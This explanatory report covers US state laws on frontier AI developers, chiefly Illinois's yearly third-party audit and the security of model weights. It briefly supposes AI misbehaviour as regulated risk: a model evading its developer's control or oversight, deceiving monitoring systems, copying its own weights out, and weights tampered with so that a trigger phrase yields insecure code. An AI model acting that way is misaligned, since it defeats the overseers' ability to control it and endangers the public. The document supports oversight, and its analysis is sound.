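# Third-party audits and cybersecurity requirements for frontier AI developers under US state law

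## Which companies do these laws cover, and how did they come about?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under these laws, the largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, follow what they have published, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also set out how they protect unreleased models against theft. Only Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, starting in 2028. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

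### Weights, frontier models and audits

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so an employee who copies an unreleased model's weights onto a private drive has taken the product itself.

These laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A general-purpose model has broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks, like the model behind a chatbot that writes code, translates and answers medical questions. A weather model would not qualify, even if its training took as much computing.

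An evaluation tests what a model can or tends to do. For example, a developer might ask its model for help with the steps of making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers. In a third-party audit, an outside body compares a company's conduct with stated requirements and reports a conclusion. An auditor might check whether the company ran the pathogen test before release, as it had promised in its published policy. A certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a company or product meets a standard, such as the ISO 27001 certificate that a cloud provider shows its customers as evidence of sound security management.

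All three states require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Only Illinois also requires an audit of whether the developer did what it had promised. No state requires developers to obtain a certificate before releasing a model.

### The two thresholds

The key definitions are almost word for word the same in California, New York and Illinois, and they depend on two numbers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of the California law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains New York's current text, and the Illinois definitions are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

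The first threshold is 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run, later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and other material modifications. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would need almost four months. The European Union's AI Act has a default threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the California bill. A company that trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer".

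The second number is $500 million in annual gross revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, exceeded this in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the obligations apply to this group. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering such things as its release date and intended uses. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

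The laws do not cover most companies that work with AI. A company that only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models, or builds applications on them, is not a frontier developer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank with billions in revenue and a customer-service chatbot built on another developer's model therefore has no duties under these laws. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has the lighter set of duties. If a large corporation controls that start-up, the corporation's revenue counts too, and the start-up becomes a large frontier developer. The revenue test lags by a year, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes "large" in 2029. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities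 in the state for their academic research.

None of the laws names the companies it applies to. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives as examples the developers of models such as ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic).

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or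 theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition includes storage, a developer can create a catastrophic risk by storing model weights carelessly, even before it has sold anything. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The words "single incident" also seem to exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as a billion dollars lost across many thousands of unconnected small frauds.

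Some published comparisons give outdated figures for New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client memorandum from the law firm Skadden, lists a threshold of 100 people and a further test of $100 million in computing costs. Those figures match the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025. The 2026 amendments replaced that text, and the current law has a threshold of 50 people, the same as the other two states, and no cost test.

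### SB 1047 and the veto

The proposal for a compulsory audit predates all three laws. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, won passage of SB 1047 in the California legislature. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

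The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have required developers to retain a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to check their compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards. The penalties were heavy compared with those that came later. If a model caused death, injury or other listed harm, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the price of the computing used in training for a first offence, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

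Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought the bill was not grounded in empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he agreed with its supporters that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Newsom did not object to the audit clause in the message.

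In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto message contradictory because it faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He wrote that some of the leading minds in AI had helped craft the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He also said the veto left companies bound only by their own voluntary commitments, which "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Two of the bill's sponsoring organisations also criticised the veto. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might materialise quickly, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy industry.

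Newsom's point about size is sound, within limits. The amount of computing is a proxy for danger, and a poor one when a small model is good at a dangerous task. But the same objection applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He apparently found the threshold easier to accept when the duties attached to it were lighter.

### The expert report and SB 53

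After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published the final version of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. In it, the group cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a warning against leaving risk information inside the companies that produce it. The group also advised lawmakers to make sure they could later change both their thresholds and what those thresholds measure.

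The report's general approach has become known by the phrase "trust but verify". Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study of how to put the California law into practice, explain the two halves. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then get the means to check what the companies claim. (Cuéllar is also among the authors of this study, and has since moved to Anthropic.)

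Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and it became the vehicle for the report's recommendations. It too contained an audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, until amendments removed it in early September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed it.

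The Assembly then passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law includes little of the verification that "trust but verify" calls for. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, employees who work on these risks are protected if they report a danger, and the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the law does not require outside inspection. Ziosi and colleagues expect that California will need to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment. The legislature partly followed the report's advice on the threshold by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions.

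### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, before California had finished. The first version was closer to SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes.

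Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, S. 8828, which replaced the earlier text with a near copy of California's law. The amended act omits the ban on release and does not require audits. Its closest provision to an audit requirement, which is also in California's law, is that a developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

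New York's law kept some differences from California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, a regulator with long experience in cybersecurity, administers the act and can write rules under it. These rules may add reporting and publication requirements. It is doubtful that they could require an audit, since the act mentions only information when it describes what the rules may add.

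Illinois followed with SB 315, which State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments, and the legislature adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. At the signing, Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Most of the act repeats the California text. The main addition is the yearly audit, which had failed twice in California, once through a veto and once through an amendment.

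| Law | In effect from | Duty to undergo an audit | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | None | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | None | Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, by an independent third party | Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

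In New York and Illinois, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, and a state agency can charge it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. Neither state lets private citizens sue over violations. The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, and a $3 million penalty is at most 0.6 percent, although a company that broke several duties could face several penalties.

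## What must the annual audit in Illinois contain?

Section 10(d) of SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, give the auditor access to its records, and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10, which contains most of the disclosure duties and the duty to follow a frontier AI framework. The state does not license or approve auditors.

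Senator Edly-Allen filed the first draft of the audit clause on 11 May 2026, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). It would have started audits in 2027 and required only that auditors follow "best practices". John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained in committee that nothing would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", Capitol News Illinois reported. On 19 May Edly-Allen filed a replacement that added rules on competence and conflicts of interest and moved the start date to 2028. Its audit clause became law word for word. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May, and Curran signed on as a co-sponsor the same day. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, and the penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's final text is also identical to the one the Senate passed.

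### When the duty starts and whom a developer may hire

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, if a company becomes "large" on 1 January 2029 because of its 2028 revenue, its duty begins on 1 April 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore qualify through the specialists it hires, but probably not if it had never worked with such specialists before its first audit, since the act requires experience. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects these conditions to leave few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence (*Illinois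 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract between the two would count. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. A $500,000 bonus for a clean report, for example, would be illegal. However, the developer may hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

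### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. For example, if the developer redacted a paragraph in its public framework on how it stores its model weights, the auditor can read that paragraph. The act mentions only "materials" and does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview employees or run tests on a model.

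In return, the developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises, forbid the auditor to keep or remove them, and demand confidentiality. These restrictions make sense because an auditor's file on a company's defences would be useful to anyone planning to steal its models. Latham & Watkins advise developers to write the protocols into the auditor's contract well in advance, and suggest adapting the rules companies already use for outside testers.

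The same restrictions could also weaken an audit, because an auditor who cannot keep notes or copies will find it hard to support a conclusion that the company disputes, or to compare one year with the next. The act has no procedure for settling disagreements over what is "reasonably necessary". An auditor given too little access could describe the limits in the report or refuse to sign it. The Attorney General might then argue that the developer had failed to have an audit performed as the act requires.

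### What the audit covers

The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Published summaries often describe the scope differently. The law firms Akerman and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole act, while the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a check against the developer's own framework. The actual scope is narrower than the whole act but broader than the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) correctly ties the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks, but that section also contains several other duties.

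| Duty of a large frontier developer | Part of the act | Covered by the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Section 10(a) | Yes |
| Review the framework yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Section 10(b) | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Section 10(c) | Yes |
| Hire an auditor and publish the audit report | Section 10(d) | Yes |
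| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Section 10(e) | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Section 10(f) | Yes |
| Redact published documents only where necessary, and explain why | Section 10(g) | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Section 15 | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | Section 18 | No |
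| Protect employees who report dangers | Section 20 | No |

The framework is the largest item. It must describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
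- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The ban on misleading statements extends the audit beyond formal documents. If an executive falsely tells a journalist that the company tests every model before employees use it, the auditor may have to consider whether that statement broke Section 10(f). Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

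Because Section 10(d) is part of Section 10, the second year's auditor can check whether the developer published the first year's report on time. The auditor can also compare the full report with the public version and judge whether the redactions were necessary.

The audit is less useful because it excludes incident reporting. Suppose a model deceives the developer's monitoring systems in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. The auditor would check whether employees followed the response procedure in the framework, but not whether the company told the state within 72 hours, unless the framework also commits the company to timely reporting. The exclusion may be an oversight, because Section 17, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal law instead, requires the federal audit to cover incident reporting.

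### The seven parts of the report

The auditor must produce a report with seven parts:

1. A description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10.
2. Any material deviations, with an explanation of each and its rationale, and any recommendations for better policies and processes.
3. A detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible.
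4. A list of the people involved in the audit.
5. The auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people.
6. The audit's methodology and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed.
7. The signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The act does not define "substantially complied" or "material". Suppose a developer's framework requires a biological weapons test before every release, and the developer tests nine models on time but tests the tenth, its most capable, two days late. One auditor might call this substantial compliance, while another might list a material deviation because of the model's capability. The act's first draft would have required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance", so the late test would have appeared in the report whichever view the auditor took.

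The auditor's test is also looser than the developer's duty. Section 10(a) requires the developer to "comply with" its framework, without the word "substantially". A developer could therefore break the law and still receive a clean report, and the act does not prevent the Attorney General from suing in that case. But the developer could cite the report as evidence of good faith if accused of falsely claiming to follow its framework.

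The third part may be the most informative. An auditor might find, for instance, that the head of safety can object to a release but cannot delay it. The act does not define "internal controls", but Latham & Watkins suggest that they could include a chief AI safety officer, oversight by the board or one of its committees, written procedures for escalating incidents, regular internal reviews, and rules for changing the framework. This part of the act is also slightly garbled, because it refers to senior personnel responsible for "such implementation" when nothing earlier in the clause mentions implementation. DLA Piper takes the phrase to mean implementation of the framework. The first draft had "ensuring compliance" instead, so the problem probably arose during the rewrite.

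### Publication, redaction and retention

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the agency that administers the act.

The developer decides what to redact and may remove material when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. For example, it might write "two paragraphs on access to the weight storage system, removed for cybersecurity".

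State officials may ask the developer for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions as in the public version. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The first draft would have let officials demand a copy with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The Illinois General Assembly's second amendment removed that right but kept the sentence about access on request, which adds almost nothing because officials already have the redacted copy.

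Even so, Section 15 exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from disclosure under the state's Freedom of Information Act. Auditors' notes and work papers are also exempt. These exemptions make sense if a developer volunteers the full report or if the Attorney General obtains it in a lawsuit. But an official who reads only the redacted copy may not know there is a reason to sue, especially if the redactions cover the most serious findings.

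The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. If a model were deployed from March 2028 to March 2031, the developer would have to keep the copy until March 2036. If the phrase covers any of the developer's frontier models, the five years would begin only after the developer had withdrawn all of them.

### Missing dates and missing standards

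The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30-day publication period begins only when the developer receives the report. A developer could arguably satisfy the duty for 2028 by signing a contract on 31 December 2028. If the audit then took six months, the first public report would appear in July 2029, about 19 months after the duty began. A developer that let an audit continue for years would risk a penalty for failing to have one performed, but the act does not specify how long an audit can take before that penalty applies. It also does not specify what period the audit must cover.

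The period matters most in the first year, because the framework duty in Illinois also begins on 1 January 2028. An audit late in 2028 would be more informative than one at the start of January, when the auditor would have no record of compliance with that duty to examine. The early auditor could still examine compliance with the rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements, which take effect a year earlier. Large developers will also have frameworks already, because California has required them since January 2026. An auditor could learn a good deal from how a company followed its California framework in 2027, but a lapse in that year would not breach the Illinois framework duty.

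The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" has drawn the most criticism. In the United States, the phrase usually refers to the standards accountants follow when auditing financial statements. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike Section 10(d). Its letter, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), argued that no such standards exist for frontier model safety, and that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk penalties.

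Other trade groups agreed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned of "process for process's sake" and asked Illinois to study first whether qualified auditors existed, as Virginia had chosen to do. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) also noted that no one licenses or oversees auditors. The Consumer Technology Association told Edly-Allen that there was no consensus on which standards auditors should follow. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to undergo the audits, supported the bill.

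No recognised body has published a standard method for auditing a frontier developer's safety practices, and SB 315 does not direct any state agency to write one. Two auditors could therefore examine the same company with different methods and reach different conclusions. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency would have issued binding auditing requirements, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models.

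The auditor must assess compliance with Section 10, so Bos goes too far in claiming that the bill has no standards for what audits should assess. Many of that section's requirements are easy to check, such as whether a transparency report appeared before or at a model's release. Existing auditing practice also has rules on planning, evidence and documentation that apply to any subject. In earlier testimony to a House committee, Bos also objected to a ban on models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in SB 315.

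The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage firms to develop the expertise. It suggested that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Akerman reported that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, pointed to "a developing robust ecosystem" of auditors that includes large international accounting firms. Demand for audits should be small, since Akerman estimates that the act covers perhaps a dozen companies. Guidance seems the easiest remedy, and it could also settle what period an audit covers and when the auditor should finish.

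### A worked example

Alder, an invented company, has revenue of $1 billion in 2026. It starts training its first frontier model on 1 June 2027 and so becomes a large frontier developer. The 90 days end on 30 August 2027, but the audit duty does not take effect until 1 January 2028, so Alder's duty begins then. If Alder had started training on 1 November 2027, its duty would have begun on 30 January 2028. Alder releases the model in October 2027 and must publish a transparency report by the release date. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the model internally.

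Alder publishes its framework on 1 January 2028, promising a fresh biological weapons test before any substantial update to a model. On 14 February, Alder hires an audit firm for a fixed fee, after checking that neither company has a financial interest in the other. The auditors read the records at Alder's offices from March to June. They find that Alder released a substantial update in April without the promised test, because the manager responsible had left and nobody had taken over the job.

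The auditors deliver their report on 30 June 2028. They conclude that Alder has substantially complied with Section 10, list the missed test as a material deviation, and recommend naming a deputy for every safety role. Alder has until 30 July to publish the summary and the redacted report and to send the redacted report to the state. It may redact details of its computer security, but redacting the missed test would be hard to justify.

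The missed test could lead to a penalty despite the favourable overall conclusion, because Section 25 penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General, who alone can bring such a case, could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If Alder also published the report six weeks late, that would be a separate violation, carrying a penalty of up to $3 million if it counts as a subsequent one. If Alder then hired no auditor in 2029, it would risk up to another $3 million. The maximum for all three would be $7 million, or 0.7 percent of its 2026 revenue.

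The actual amounts would depend on the severity of each violation, so the total could be lower. The act leaves unclear whether a "subsequent" violation is any later one or only one that follows a penalty for the first. It sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement but no daily penalty for a missing audit. Auditors would face no penalty under the act, even for certifying a false report, because Section 25 applies only to large frontier developers. Other laws, such as those on fraud, might apply to them.

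### Companies write the rules that the auditor checks

The main objection to the audit is that it tests a company against rules the company wrote itself. Section 10(a) lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Each developer chooses its danger thresholds, tests and safeguards. The auditor does not have to judge whether those choices are adequate or whether the model is safe.

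This can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test every model and misses one test in ten, while another promises to consult experts "where appropriate" and never does. The auditor may report a material deviation for the first developer and none for the second. The NYU Stern Center, which supports the law, found that several companies already use wording that no auditor could meaningfully check, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

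Supporters reply that the audit turns public promises into obligations that someone outside the company regularly checks. California's Attorney General can already sue a developer that breaks its framework, but first has to find out about it, perhaps from an employee, an incident report or a journalist. In Illinois, an outsider with access to internal records will look for breaches every year. Cooley describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work, and warns clients that regulators could use audit reports as "roadmaps" to a company's weaknesses.

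The auditor examines compliance with the company's own rules and with those set by the legislature, which include deadlines, the required contents of transparency reports and a ban on misleading statements. The auditor also assesses internal controls, and so can criticise weak management even where the developer's framework commits it to little. A developer must describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards, and if it commits to following a particular standard, the auditor can check that it does.

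These replies show that the audit can catch broken promises, but they do not answer the complaint that a company may promise too little. The NYU Stern Center wants other states to define what an adequate framework must contain. That would be harder, because experts still disagree about how to measure safety, and it would carry more legal risk. Akerman argues that Illinois deliberately limited the law to disclosure and audits to avoid constitutional challenges, and contrasts SB 315 with a 2024 Colorado law that required AI developers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law, the federal government joined the case against the state, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect.

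## What do the state laws require for the security of model weights?

As with the rest of the frontier AI framework, the three states let large frontier developers set their own security rules. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights and then follow that description. No state sets a minimum level of protection, and a developer that discovers a theft of its weights generally has to report it only if the theft has caused death or injury. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required reasonable security and the reporting of dangerous thefts even before anyone was harmed.

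### What the clause covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 use the same clause. It requires a framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company.

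"Transfer" covers theft, where someone copies the weights to a place the developer did not approve. "Modification" covers tampering, where the weights may never leave the developer's computers. For example, an intruder could retrain a model slightly so that it writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The developer might then release the model with this hidden flaw.

The clause does not mention access. An intruder could use an unreleased model on the developer's own servers to plan an attack without transferring or modifying any weights. The definition of a critical safety incident is broader on this point because it includes unauthorised access.

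Because of the words "internal or external parties", a framework must address both hackers and the company's own staff, such as an engineer who sells a copy of the model weights to a competitor. A model that copies its own weights out of the company may not count as a "party", since the word normally refers to people and organisations. However, a separate item in the framework covers the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight.

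None of the acts specifies who can authorize a transfer. Presumably the developer can, so sending the weights to a business partner with poor security would not be "unauthorized" if the developer's management had approved it.

The definition of a model weight also limits the clause to the numbers that training adjusts. This leaves out training data, computer code and research notes, even though a competitor with those could build a similar model more cheaply. The weights must also belong to a frontier model, meaning one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the clause does not protect copies that developers save during training before the model passes that threshold, such as one saved after 6 × 10^25 operations.

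### Does "unreleased" cover a model that customers already use?

No act defines "unreleased", and the word could describe either the model or its weights. Suppose a company opens a new chatbot to the public in March but keeps the weights on its own servers. If "unreleased" describes the model, the clause stops applying in March. If it describes the weights, the clause applies for as long as the company keeps them secret, and would exclude only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

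The rules on transparency reports give some support to the narrower reading. A developer must publish a model's "release date" by the time it deploys the model, and the acts define deploying as making a model available to a third party for use. In that context, releasing a model seems to mean offering it to customers. On either reading, lending a model to outside testers does not count as deploying it.

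The broader reading seems better. The legislatures had already defined "deploy" and could have used that word here. Weights are also as useful to a thief just after a launch as just before. California's act also requires that it be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Still, until a court or regulator settles the question, a developer could plausibly argue that it need not publicly describe how it protects the models it already sells.

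### How the duty works

A developer's duty to follow its own framework is already in force in California. It begins in New York on 1 January 2027 and in Illinois a year later. If a framework promises that two employees will approve every copy of the weights, and a manager makes a copy alone to meet a deadline, the company has violated its framework, even if the copy never leaves the building. In any of the three states, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the framework had promised only "appropriate access controls", the manager's copy might not have violated it.

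In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "very light-touch". It noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

New York's wording is slightly stronger. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's Attorney General could therefore argue that a single sentence about following industry practice does not comply. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing a near copy of California's law, and that legislators then won a few stronger provisions.

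A developer may redact details of its security before publishing the framework. It must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible because a public list of the servers that hold the weights would help a thief, but it also leaves outsiders with little information for judging the developer's security. No act gives state officials an express right to read the unredacted framework. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General that right. In Illinois, the yearly auditor will be able to read the full text.

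The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what a company tells the public about its security. If a company told customers that no employee acting alone could copy the weights, when 40 engineers could, it would probably break the law in all three states, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so the clause on weights does not apply to them. They still have duties on false statements and incident reports, but the penalty provisions in all three acts cover only large frontier developers, so the acts set no fine for a smaller developer that breaks those duties.

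### When a developer must report a theft

All three acts use the same wording, which treats unauthorised access to model weights, tampering with them or exfiltrating them as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The provision applies to any frontier model, released or not.

The states set different deadlines for reporting an incident. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, counted from that point or from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Because these periods depend on what the developer knows, they may start late for a company that monitors its systems poorly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to set up monitoring for unauthorised access to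 weights.

A developer in any of the three states must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone. This rule does not cover a theft of model weights by terrorists who have not yet harmed anyone, because a theft becomes a "critical safety incident" only once somebody has suffered harm.

At 9 am on Monday 6 March 2028, security staff at Alder, the invented company from the audit example, discover that a contractor has copied the weights of an unreleased model to a server abroad. Alder's tests have shown that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed.

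- In California, Alder does not have to report the theft to the Office of Emergency Services.
- In New York, Alder does not have to tell the new office in the Department of Financial Services, unless that office has adopted a rule that requires it.
- In Illinois, Alder does not have to tell the state's emergency management agency or the Attorney General. But the auditor will check whether Alder followed its own security practices and may learn of the theft that way, perhaps months later.

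Alder may stay silent in all three states unless it has promised in its framework to notify the authorities, but it may not publicly claim that its weights have never left its systems.

Suppose the thieves then use the model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. Alder learns of this, and of its model's role, at 9 am on Monday 12 June. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 am on Thursday 15 June, 101 days after it discovered the theft, and to California by 27 June. If the thieves are about to attack another hospital, Alder must also warn a suitable authority by 13 June.

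The value of the weights makes no difference, because a property loss of more than $1 billion can count as a catastrophe only if the model itself has done one of the listed things, such as committing a theft without human oversight. The contractor's theft does not qualify. If the model had deceived Alder's monitoring systems to copy itself out, Alder would probably have had to report that at once. Such deception is a critical safety incident, even without an injury, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

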